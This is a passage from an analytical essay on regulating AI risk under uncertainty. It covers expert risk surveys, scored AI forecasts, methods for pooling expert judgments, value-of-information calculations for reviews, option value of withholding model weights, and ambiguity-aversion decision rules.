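A range works for a single quantity, such as the number of attackers. To rate the severity of a harm, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead spread 100 points over five levels. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, the researchers showed experts the group's answers and reasons. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

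The points preserve information that a single severity score would lose. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on the middle level, "substantial," and another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic." On a scale from 1 to 5, both average 3. But the survey defined substantial financial harm as $1 million to $100 million, and catastrophic harm as more than $100 billion or a million deaths. The second expert therefore expects a loss of at least $50 billion, compared with at most $100 million for the first.

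On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, that figure would fall to 12%, and five risks would remain above 10%.

The 21.5% average has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how unsure each expert was. If a thousand experts with almost no evidence all answered "about 20%," the interval would be tiny. A rule that used it as a measure of confidence would therefore reward a developer for recruiting more people, regardless of what they knew.

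These judgments cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The researchers describe the figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies," and note that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. Checking the forecasts will be difficult even in 2030, because a forecast of 21.5% is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening, and some harms, such as damage to democratic norms, may never have an agreed measurement. The estimates may also skew high, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

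The experts agreed fairly well on typical harm but much less on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. So confidence was lowest about the outcomes that an AI risk rule most needs to prevent.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has been able to score some of its AI forecasts. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to four AI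 results that then came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

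Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Faster general progress in language models could produce all four results in the table, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating them as independent would overstate the surprise, giving well-calibrated superforecasters only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of seeing all four. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

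The institute's work on biological weapons connects the underestimation of AI progress to an estimate of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to a Forecasting Research Institute memo, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert did not expect models to match the virologists before 2030. The institute then ran the test with the biosecurity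 group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about when the ability would arrive, and this affected their estimate of the harm. If matching the virologists was enough to justify the higher figure, the risk was already five times the baseline by their own estimates. They had estimated the risk under these conditions but didn't know that the conditions already held. A test revealed the error, whereas more discussion might only have brought them closer to agreement on the wrong date.

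Another test produced the opposite error. It was a trial described by one of its co-authors in a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to the post, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether novices could use such help at a laboratory bench. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

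*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that compared novices using the internet with novices using language models. While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not significant.

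Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Still, the forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, and that did not happen.

Across these studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and in the laboratory trial they overestimated how much it would help people. Assuming that every risk is somewhat worse than experts think would have corrected the first error but made the second one larger. This weakens the case for automatically raising the risk level when confidence is low. It is a weaker argument against requiring more testing, since testing exposed both errors.

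Resolved forecasts have not yet helped identify which experts to trust, the role that seed questions play in Cooke's model. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks, so a regulator could not have used the resolved questions to choose between the worried experts and the sceptical ones.

### When experts disagree

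If ranges are unreliable, disagreement between experts might be a better sign of uncertainty, and it contains information that individual ranges leave out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed forecasts of AI progress from a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts' uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

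The standard way to separate the two is

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' averages

Suppose one expert's forecast centers on 40 and another's on 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within each expert's forecast is 100, and the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, so the combined standard deviation is about 14, compared with 10 for either expert alone. A rule that relied on one expert's range would miss half of the variance, and no one could tell from that expert's answer alone.

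The choice of panel can also matter. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced an earlier study in which two panels of human cybersecurity experts estimated how often criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The two panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points per question. For the hardest task, the average answers ranged from 38% to 82%. A developer who consulted only one panel could report close agreement within it without learning that the other panel would have disagreed.

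Disagreement is still an imperfect reason to increase scrutiny. Experts may disagree because a question is poorly worded, as with the ransom payments, in which case the question should be rewritten. They may also disagree about values. In the survey of 272 experts, participants disagreed about how much responsibility various companies and institutions should bear for AI risks, which the researchers attribute largely to different views about fairness and liability. More tests of a system would not resolve that dispute. Agreement doesn't show that experts are right either, since most of the biosecurity experts wrongly expected the virology result to be years away.

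### One probability, many kinds of ignorance

The widest disagreement concerns human extinction. Lohn discusses a study in which a group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap. Lohn argues that readers can't tell from the two numbers what the groups disagree about.

The argument uses the three shares from the die example, which Lohn writes as a triplet: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, or [C, N, I]. The probability is C/(C + N). Many triplets give a probability of 0.25, including these two:

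- [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims to have all the relevant evidence and finds that most of it points to safety. Plausibility, which is C + I, is 0.25.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from an expert who has almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 0.997.

A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell these two experts apart. The first expert claims to have nothing left to learn, while more research could greatly change the second expert's mind.

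The sceptics and the worried group could even have the same amount of evidence for catastrophe. In Lohn's example, the sceptics have 0.0005 for catastrophe, 0.4995 for safety and 0.5 unknown, while the worried group has 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The resulting probabilities of catastrophe are 0.001 and 0.25. The groups would then differ only about how strong the evidence for safety is and how much remains unknown.

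Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the real groups. In interviews, the worried experts cited cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and the sceptics replied that sweeping changes tend to be slow. This suggests that the two groups did weigh the evidence for catastrophe differently. They also differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. That difference may reflect different ways of handling ignorance, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have measured this.

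Much of the gap in this example comes from the formula. If an analyst split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety instead of leaving it out, the sceptics' probability would be 0.25 and the worried group's 0.50, a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one from the same evidence. When ignorance is this large, the best estimate depends mostly on the convention used to allocate it, so a rule that sets requirements by the best estimate alone implicitly relies on such a convention.

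### Combining two experts

An institution that consults several experts needs one answer to compare with its threshold. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will occur, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

The calculation starts by multiplying their shares together:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
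- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. *Dempster's rule* discards it and divides what remains by 1 − 0.29, which gives a combined triplet of [0.042, 0.958, 0] and a plausibility of 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, on the view that contradictions between experts show that something is unknown. This gives a triplet of [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

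If a policy required extra scrutiny whenever plausibility reached 5%, the same judgments from these two experts would trigger it when combined under Yager's rule but not under Dempster's.

Dempster's rule gives a 4.2% chance of catastrophe, lower than either expert's figure. This makes sense if the experts have separate evidence, because each leans toward safety and two independent reasons to expect safety are stronger than one. But experts on AI risk often read the same papers and study the same test results. In that case, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which produces a compromise between the experts without counting their evidence twice. With equal weights, it multiplies the two experts' shares for each outcome and takes the square root, giving 0.173 for catastrophe and 0.825 for safety. Scaling these to add up to one gives 17.4% for catastrophe.

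The results also depend on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80% of their answers. If they meant ignorance, the combined evidence would make catastrophe fully plausible. Lohn also considers an analyst who regards both experts as only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of each triplet into ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining share means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
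| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety | Logarithmic pooling | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of safety, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules matters most when experts contradict each other and admit no ignorance. The two rules give nearly the same results once the analyst allows for substantial ignorance.

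The separate design has the same problem. In the first two rows, the probability C/(C + N) is 4.2% under both rules, just below a 5% threshold, but it is 17.4% with logarithmic pooling. A regulator who uses only the best estimate still has to decide whether the experts' evidence is independent, and a developer free to make that choice after seeing the answers could pick the method that keeps its system below the threshold. Lohn says that no single method suits every case, so a rule with a numerical threshold would need to specify how to combine the experts' answers before anyone collects them.

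## Does uncertainty justify more review if only expected harm counts?

Some people dislike unknown odds and would pay extra to avoid them. If only expected harm counts, that dislike plays no part in the decision. The decision-maker multiplies the harm from each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the lowest total. This is the standard Bayesian position in decision theory, in which the decision-maker expresses ignorance as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.

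### Deciding today

An accident costs 100 units, and Systems A and B both have an average accident rate of 1%. Without safeguards, each system therefore has an expected cost of 1 unit. Safeguards cost 2 units per system, so someone who has to decide today should not add them to either system. The average already includes B's one-in-ten chance of being far more dangerous, so an extra penalty for uncertainty would count that chance twice.

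In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) imagines a "definitive number", the probability that a person would adopt on learning it. For B, that number is either 0.1% or 9.1%. Howard reasons that anyone who has to act without learning which it is should use the mean of the possible values. A thousand systems like B would have about ten accidents in total, the same as a thousand systems like A.

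Howard specifies the mean because some analysts had suggested the median, and the two can differ greatly. The two experts from the first section both said 1%, one with a range of 0.8% to 1.2% and the other with a range of 0.1% to 9%. If 1% is each expert's median, these are 90% ranges, and each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the first expert's mean is about 1.01% and the second's is about 2.5%. At 2.5%, safeguards that cost 2 are worth buying. Low confidence can therefore justify safeguards on expected cost alone, but only by raising the mean. A separate design would also account for this if it used experts' means.

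Once the decision-maker has the mean, describing the uncertainty further has no value for a final decision that has to be made now, as *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues. This counts against a linked design, and also against the separate design's practice of reporting confidence beside the estimate, at least when nobody can act on the report later.

Medical researchers have made similar arguments. According to *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, the choice between two treatments should depend on their mean net benefits, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes, who should take the one that looks better on current evidence but might collect more bus times before the next trip. On this view, uncertainty is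 a reason to do more research, but not to reject the option with the better estimate.

### Ten years without a review

Suppose that the accident rates are yearly, and that both systems run for ten years without safeguards while nobody reacts to accidents. It seems natural to expect that B is more likely to have one, but the opposite is true. The chance of at least one accident is

- for A, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%
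- for B, 0.9 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.909¹⁰) = 7.0%

Both systems average 0.1 accidents over the ten years, but B's accidents are concentrated in the case where its rate is high. B has a 2.3% chance of two or more accidents, compared with 0.4% for A. Howard shows more generally that the probability of a given number of accidents depends on the spread and shape of the uncertainty about the accident rate, as well as on the mean rate.

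If every accident causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm over ten years is 10 units for both systems, and the decision-maker should still treat them alike. But some catastrophes, such as human extinction, can happen only once. For those, B is safer over ten years, even though experts know less about it.

An accident would also change what people should believe about B. The chance that B is the dangerous kind would rise from 10% to 91%, and its chance of an accident in the following year would rise from 1% to 8.3%. A's chance of an accident would stay at 1%. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power, where one plant's failure can greatly increase the probability analysts should assign to a failure at a similar plant. B should get safeguards after an accident, but a review could provide some of the same information without one.

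### What a review of B is worth

The *value of information* is the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing a study's findings. An analyst can calculate it before the study is carried out by working out the best response to each possible finding and weighting that response's loss by the probability of the finding. Raiffa and Schlaifer helped popularize this kind of calculation in the 1960s with *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

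Suppose a perfect review would reveal B's true rate. There is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1%, in which case B goes without safeguards at an expected cost of 0.1. There is a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, in which case B gets safeguards at a cost of 2. The expected cost with the review is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. The expected cost without it is 1, so the review is worth 0.71. The same review of A is worth nothing, because everyone already knows A's rate.

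Real reviews are sometimes wrong. Suppose a review raises an alarm for 80% of systems with the high rate and 5% of systems with the low rate, and B gets safeguards only after an alarm.

| B's true rate | Review result | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | Alarm | 0.08 | 2 | 0.160 |
| 9.1% | No alarm | 0.02 | 9.1 | 0.182 |
| 0.1% | Alarm | 0.045 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 0.1% | No alarm | 0.855 | 0.1 | 0.086 |
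| Total | | 1 | | 0.52 |

This review is worth about 0.48, or two-thirds as much as a perfect one. The developer should do the review if it costs 0.3, but if it costs 0.6, the developer should skip it and run B without safeguards.

An inexpensive first test can make review more worthwhile by showing when a fuller review is unnecessary. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Evaluators would begin with inexpensive tests and move to more demanding ones if the first results were inconclusive or suggested higher risk. In their example, evaluators assess a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. They could start with HonestCyberEval, a low-cost test that points the model to the relevant code. A model that fails even with this help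 is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so only models that pass need a harder, more realistic test.

Suppose a screening test for B costs 0.02, never misses the high rate and gives a false alarm for 40% of systems with the low rate. Used alone, the test is worth only about 0.03. But if the developer pays 0.3 for the full review only after the screening test raises an alarm, the developer has a 54% chance of avoiding the review. The expected gain after all testing costs then rises from 0.18 to 0.38, provided that the two tests' errors are independent.

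### When a finding could change the decision

Safeguards that cost 2 are worth using if B's accident rate is above 2%. B's two possible rates fall on either side of that threshold, so learning the true rate has value. The next table shows how the value of perfect information about B changes with the cost of safeguards.

| Cost of safeguards | Best decision without a review | Value of perfect information |
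|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Safeguards | 0 |
| 0.5 | Safeguards | 0.36 |
| 1 | Either | 0.81 |
| 2 | No safeguards | 0.71 |
| 5 | No safeguards | 0.41 |
| 10 | No safeguards | 0 |

If safeguards cost 10, they aren't worth buying even at a rate of 9.1%, and if they cost 0.05, they are worth buying even at the low rate. No finding could change the decision in either case. B is equally uncertain in every row, but a review is most valuable where the decision is closest. In the second row, a review is valuable because it might show that B doesn't need safeguards it would otherwise get.

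A wide range is therefore a poor reason to require review. Suppose safeguards cost 2 again, and System C is equally likely to have a rate of 3% or 21%. C needs safeguards at either rate, so a review to decide whether to add them is worth nothing. System D is equally likely to have a rate of 1.5% or 2.5%. Its range is one percentage point wide but includes the 2% threshold, so perfect information about D is worth 0.25.

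This suggests a different stopping point from the one Mougan and colleagues recommend, which is when evaluators are confident enough in the risk estimate. If only expected cost counts, testing should stop once no further test is worth its cost, even if the estimate is still very uncertain. For C, this means not testing at all.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British safety standard. A company could pay an inspector £350 to check each image, rely on the model, or send an inspector only the images with apparently serious defects. The model correctly classified all 60 test images of a defect called lack of penetration, but got 5 of 77 images of sound welds wrong. Even so, further testing was worth up to £5,107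 per 100 images for lack of penetration and nothing for sound welds. For lack of penetration, the strategies' costs were close enough that learning more about the model's errors could change which strategy was cheapest, but this was not expected for sound welds.

Another rule can fix the decision in advance. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates that a $140,000 trial of a proposed AI system would provide information worth $335,104. But the system's risk category was above the organization's limit even with every required control in place, so the organization could not have deployed it at the proposed scale whatever the trial found. The trial therefore had no value for that decision, though it might have helped with a smaller version.

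A simple check of whether an expert's range crosses the threshold can miss important cases. Suppose the chance that B has the high rate is 4% instead of 10%. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are then all 0.1%, so the expert's 90% range lies entirely below the threshold. Even so, perfect information would be worth 0.28. Experts' 90% ranges also tend to be too narrow, so a regulator who relied on them would overlook more systems like this one. The regulator would do better to ask experts for the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, and how far above it could be.

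### Reviews that take too long

Suppose B will be in use for one year and its costs accrue evenly. If the imperfect review takes six months and B runs without safeguards in the meantime, the findings can affect only the second half of the year, so the review's value falls from 0.48 to 0.24. If the review takes the whole year, it has no value for B, though the findings may still help with a similar successor. Anthropic ran into this problem with a slow laboratory trial.

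The developer could instead hold B back until the review is finished. That would avoid 0.5 units of expected harm from accidents over the six months, but it would also delay B's benefits. If those are worth 0.2 units a month, the delay loses 1.2 units of benefit, which is more than the 0.5 and the review's remaining 0.24 combined. The developer should then run the review while B is in use.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar trade-off for a pause in AI development. During a pause, researchers learn more about safety, but people remain exposed to the AI models already in use. In the main scenario, a one-month pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk of catastrophe) by 0.117. Later pauses help less, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI model is by then dangerous and little risk from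 further development is left to prevent. Moving computing power into safety research makes learning 2.16 times as fast, but extends the period in which a pause helps by less than a month. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions, and the pattern could reverse if stronger AI models made later safety research much more productive.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting is more valuable when acting now would rule out a choice later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value was uncertain. The landowner can delay development but can't undo it. If people will learn more about the wilderness's value over time, preserving it has an added benefit that simply comparing averages leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the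 same idea independently. The OECD calls this added benefit *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall them once other people have copies. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards at any time.

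Suppose B will be used for two years, publishing its weights adds a benefit of 0.5 a year, and its accident rate will become clear after the first year.

- **Publish now.** The expected accident cost is 1 a year and the benefit is 0.5 a year, so the net cost over two years is 1.
- **Wait a year.** The first year costs 1. In the second, there is a 90% chance that the developer publishes, for a net gain of 0.4, and a 10% chance that it keeps the weights private and pays 2 for safeguards. The total net cost is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.84.

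Waiting is better by 0.16. For A, whose rate is already known, waiting would lose a year's benefit of 0.5 and gain nothing. Low confidence can therefore be a reason for a temporary restriction, even if only expected harm counts.

If the developer learned nothing during the year, waiting would bring a net loss of 1.5. Learning reduces this to 0.84, so the quasi-option value is 0.66. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this value of learning from the *Dixit–Pindyck option value*, the net value of keeping the option open, which here is 0.16. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the corresponding rule for business investment, which is to commit only when delay costs more than the information is expected to be worth. If publishing B brought 0.8 a year instead of 0.5, the developer should publish at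 once, because a year's delay would lose more than the 0.66 gained from learning.

Paying for safeguards can also be irreversible, if the developer can't recover the money. Suppose a one-time payment of 1.5 would protect B for as long as it is in use. Paying now is better than never paying, because two years without safeguards have an expected loss of 2. But if B's rate will become clear after a year, the developer can wait and pay only if the rate turns out to be high. Waiting has an expected loss of 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.24, which is lower than the 1.5 for paying now. In this example, the uncertainty that earlier favored withholding the weights is a reason to delay the safeguards.

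An irreversible accident differs from an irreversible decision. The estimate of an accident's harm should already include its permanence, which raises the expected harm of A and B equally. Option value comes from being able to act on what people learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work warning that a series of decisions creates a real option only if someone has a credible right to choose later and the possible loss is limited. If nobody has the authority to restrict B after a bad finding, there is no point in waiting for the finding.

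Economists disagree about how widely irreversibility favors caution. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need modification when people can choose partial development instead of all or nothing. An AI developer has similar intermediate choices, such as releasing a model to a few partners. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

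### Why the argument favors scrutiny over safeguards

Automatic safeguards for B would have an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for doing nothing and 0.52 plus the burden of the review for adding safeguards only after an alarm. Since doing nothing has a lower expected loss than automatic safeguards, these numbers can't justify the stricter-tier form of the linked design for B.

A safety buffer could still be useful as a rough correction, because medians and overconfident estimates often fall below the true average. But its size should match the likely error in the average, which the width of the range alone doesn't determine.

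This result depends on the 10% chance that B has the high rate. If that chance were 22%, B's average rate would be just over 2%, and safeguards would be worth buying without any review. An expert who can't say whether the chance is closer to 10% or 22% can't use this calculation to choose between reviewing B and buying safeguards without review.

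## What changes if unknown odds count against a system in themselves?

Many people would rather face System A than System B, even after they see that both average one accident in a hundred. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the odds *ambiguity*, and a dislike of it *ambiguity aversion*. The calculations so far gave that dislike no weight. If it deserves some, a regulator could have a reason to treat B more strictly than A despite their equal averages.

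### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity aversion became a problem for decision theory through a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $10 if it wins:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
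| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and on red or yellow than on black or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice suggests they think black is more likely than red, and the second suggests they think the opposite, since a yellow ball wins either of those bets.

These choices break the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms on which the statistician Leonard Savage based his theory of expected utility in 1954. Under that principle, a case in which two options give the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them, so adding "or yellow" to both bets shouldn't change which one people prefer. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't want to obey the axioms in such situations, and that their choices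 are deliberate and orderly.

Brian Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives a medical example. A doctor thinks each of two patients has a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, but the other patient's results conflict. Expected utility theory requires the same recommendation for both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the patient whose results conflict.

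Experiments have generally confirmed Ellsberg's prediction that people prefer known odds when betting on gains. The results for losses are less clear, and in some studies most people preferred the unknown odds. AI risk rules are mostly about losses, so people's preferences are weak support for penalizing B.

### Judging B by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The decision-maker works out an option's expected utility under every probability in the set and judges the option by the lowest result. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*:

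V(f) = min over all p in C of Eₚ[u(f)]

Here f is the option, u measures how good each outcome is, C is the set of probabilities and Eₚ is the average under probability p. The rule fits the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment. At worst, a bet on black has a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on red has none, while a bet on red or yellow has a 2/3 chance and a bet on black or yellow has 1/3.

For losses, the rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Let q be the chance that B has the high accident rate of 9.1%. B's expected loss without safeguards is then 0.1 + 9q. If the experts can't rule out any value of q, the worst case is q = 1, which gives an expected loss of 9.1. Safeguards cost 2, so the rule requires them for B. A has only one possible accident rate, so its expected loss without safeguards stays at 1, which is less than safeguards cost, and the rule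 doesn't require them.

This amounts to an extreme stricter-tier rule, because it would treat B the same way even if the experts thought the high rate was almost impossible but couldn't exclude it. A smaller set gives a milder rule. For example, an expert who can't say whether q is closer to 10% or 22% might still say that it lies between 5% and 22%. B's worst expected loss is then 2.08, which is just high enough for the rule to require safeguards. For an expert who is sure that q is 10%, the set has one member and the rule gives the same answer as expected loss.

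The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of set, and Hill objects that this choice mixes evidence with taste. Suppose one regulator allows any value of q and another allows only 5% to 22%. The second regulator may have better evidence or may just be more willing to take chances, and the maxmin formula has no separate terms for the two. Experts' reported ranges have the same problem. A wider range is more likely to be right but less useful, and how an expert balances the two is partly a value judgment.

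### A penalty of adjustable size

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the *smooth model* in 2005. It keeps the experts' odds of 90 to 10 and adds a penalty for not knowing which rate is the true one:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(Eₚ[u(f)])

The weight μ(p) is how likely the decision-maker thinks it is that p is the right probability. The curve φ expresses the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the model gives the same choices as expected utility. If it bends the right way, bad possibilities count for more than their share. With an exponential curve, the result for losses, converted back into the original units, is

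adjusted loss = (1/a) × ln(average of exp(a × loss))

where a larger a means more aversion. For B without safeguards, the average is 0.9 × exp(0.1a) + 0.1 × exp(9.1a). The adjusted loss is 1.46 if a is 0.1, and 3.00 if a is 0.3. A's adjusted loss is 1 for any a. A regulator with a = 0.3 would therefore order safeguards for B at a cost of 2, and a regulator with a = 0.1 would not. The decision changes at about 0.18.

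No fact about B determines the right value of a. Two regulators can agree on all the evidence, make opposite decisions and both be consistent. A rule based on this model would have to specify a value for a, which few people have any intuition about and which would change if someone measured losses in thousands instead of millions.

The model also faces a more basic objection, which Hill discusses. If experts can give precise odds for B's two possible rates, they can combine them into an overall accident rate of 1%, and it is unclear why they shouldn't use it. Someone who treats a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance seems to have made an arithmetic mistake. Marinacci replies that one layer of uncertainty is chance and the other is ignorance, and a person may reasonably dislike one more than the other. On this view, B's adjusted loss is higher than A's only because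 B has one true rate that nobody knows. If a lottery chose B's rate every morning with odds of 90 to 10, B's adjusted loss would be 1, the same as A's.

Ambiguity aversion also changes the value of a review. The next table shows the value under each rule of the earlier imperfect review, which has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It assumes that the regulator can ignore the findings if that is better.

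| Rule | B's loss without safeguards | Best choice without a review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.00 | No safeguards | 0.48 |
| Smooth model, a = 0.1 | 1.46 | No safeguards | 0.89 |
| Smooth model, a = 0.3 | 3.00 | Safeguards | 1.30 |
| Maxmin, q from 5% to 22% | 2.08 | Safeguards | 1.10 |
| Maxmin, any q | 9.10 | Safeguards | 0 |

Moderate ambiguity aversion makes the review about two to three times as valuable, which supports the investigation form of the linked design. The value falls to zero in the last row, where the regulator considers only the worst case. This regulator worries that a dangerous B could pass the review, and so keeps the safeguards whatever the review finds. Even a perfect review would have no value in advance, because in the worst case it would only confirm that B needs safeguards. Extreme aversion therefore supports immediate safeguards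 and gives no reason for scrutiny.

### Confidence that rises with the stakes

Under maxmin, a regulator uses the same set of probabilities for a small decision as for a large one. Hill considers this unreasonable. Someone who knows nothing about an urn's contents might assume the worst before a billion-dollar bet, but hardly before a one-dollar bet. Under the rule Hill (2013) developed in *Confidence and decision*, the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before relying on it.

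The rule starts with a *confidence ranking*, a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. Smaller sets support more precise claims, but experts hold those claims with less confidence. Hill compares the ranking to circles of scientists, with a few leading figures in the middle, then all full professors, then all active researchers, then the whole scientific community. A claim that only the inner circle agrees on deserves less confidence than one that everybody accepts.

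For B, the ranking might look like this:

| Confidence | What experts will say about q | B's worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It is 10% | 1.00 |
| Medium | It is between 5% and 22% | 2.08 |
| High | It could be anything | 9.10 |

A *cautiousness coefficient*, D, assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. The decision-maker can then apply maxmin to that set:

V(f) = min over all p in D(f) of Eₚ[u(f)]

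Suppose a developer wants to try B with a hundredth of its users, which reduces the loss from an accident to 1 unit and the cost of safeguards to 0.02. The regulator might accept low confidence for a trial of that size. The expected loss without safeguards is then 0.01, which is less than 0.02, so B doesn't need them. For a full release, the regulator might require medium confidence. The worst expected loss without safeguards is then 2.08, which is more than the 2 units they cost, so B gets them. Expected loss and ordinary maxmin would each give the same answer at both scales, because dividing all the amounts by 100 doesn't change which option is better. The exponential version of the smooth model responds to scale, but it uses a single number for both the dislike of ambiguity and how that dislike grows with the stakes.

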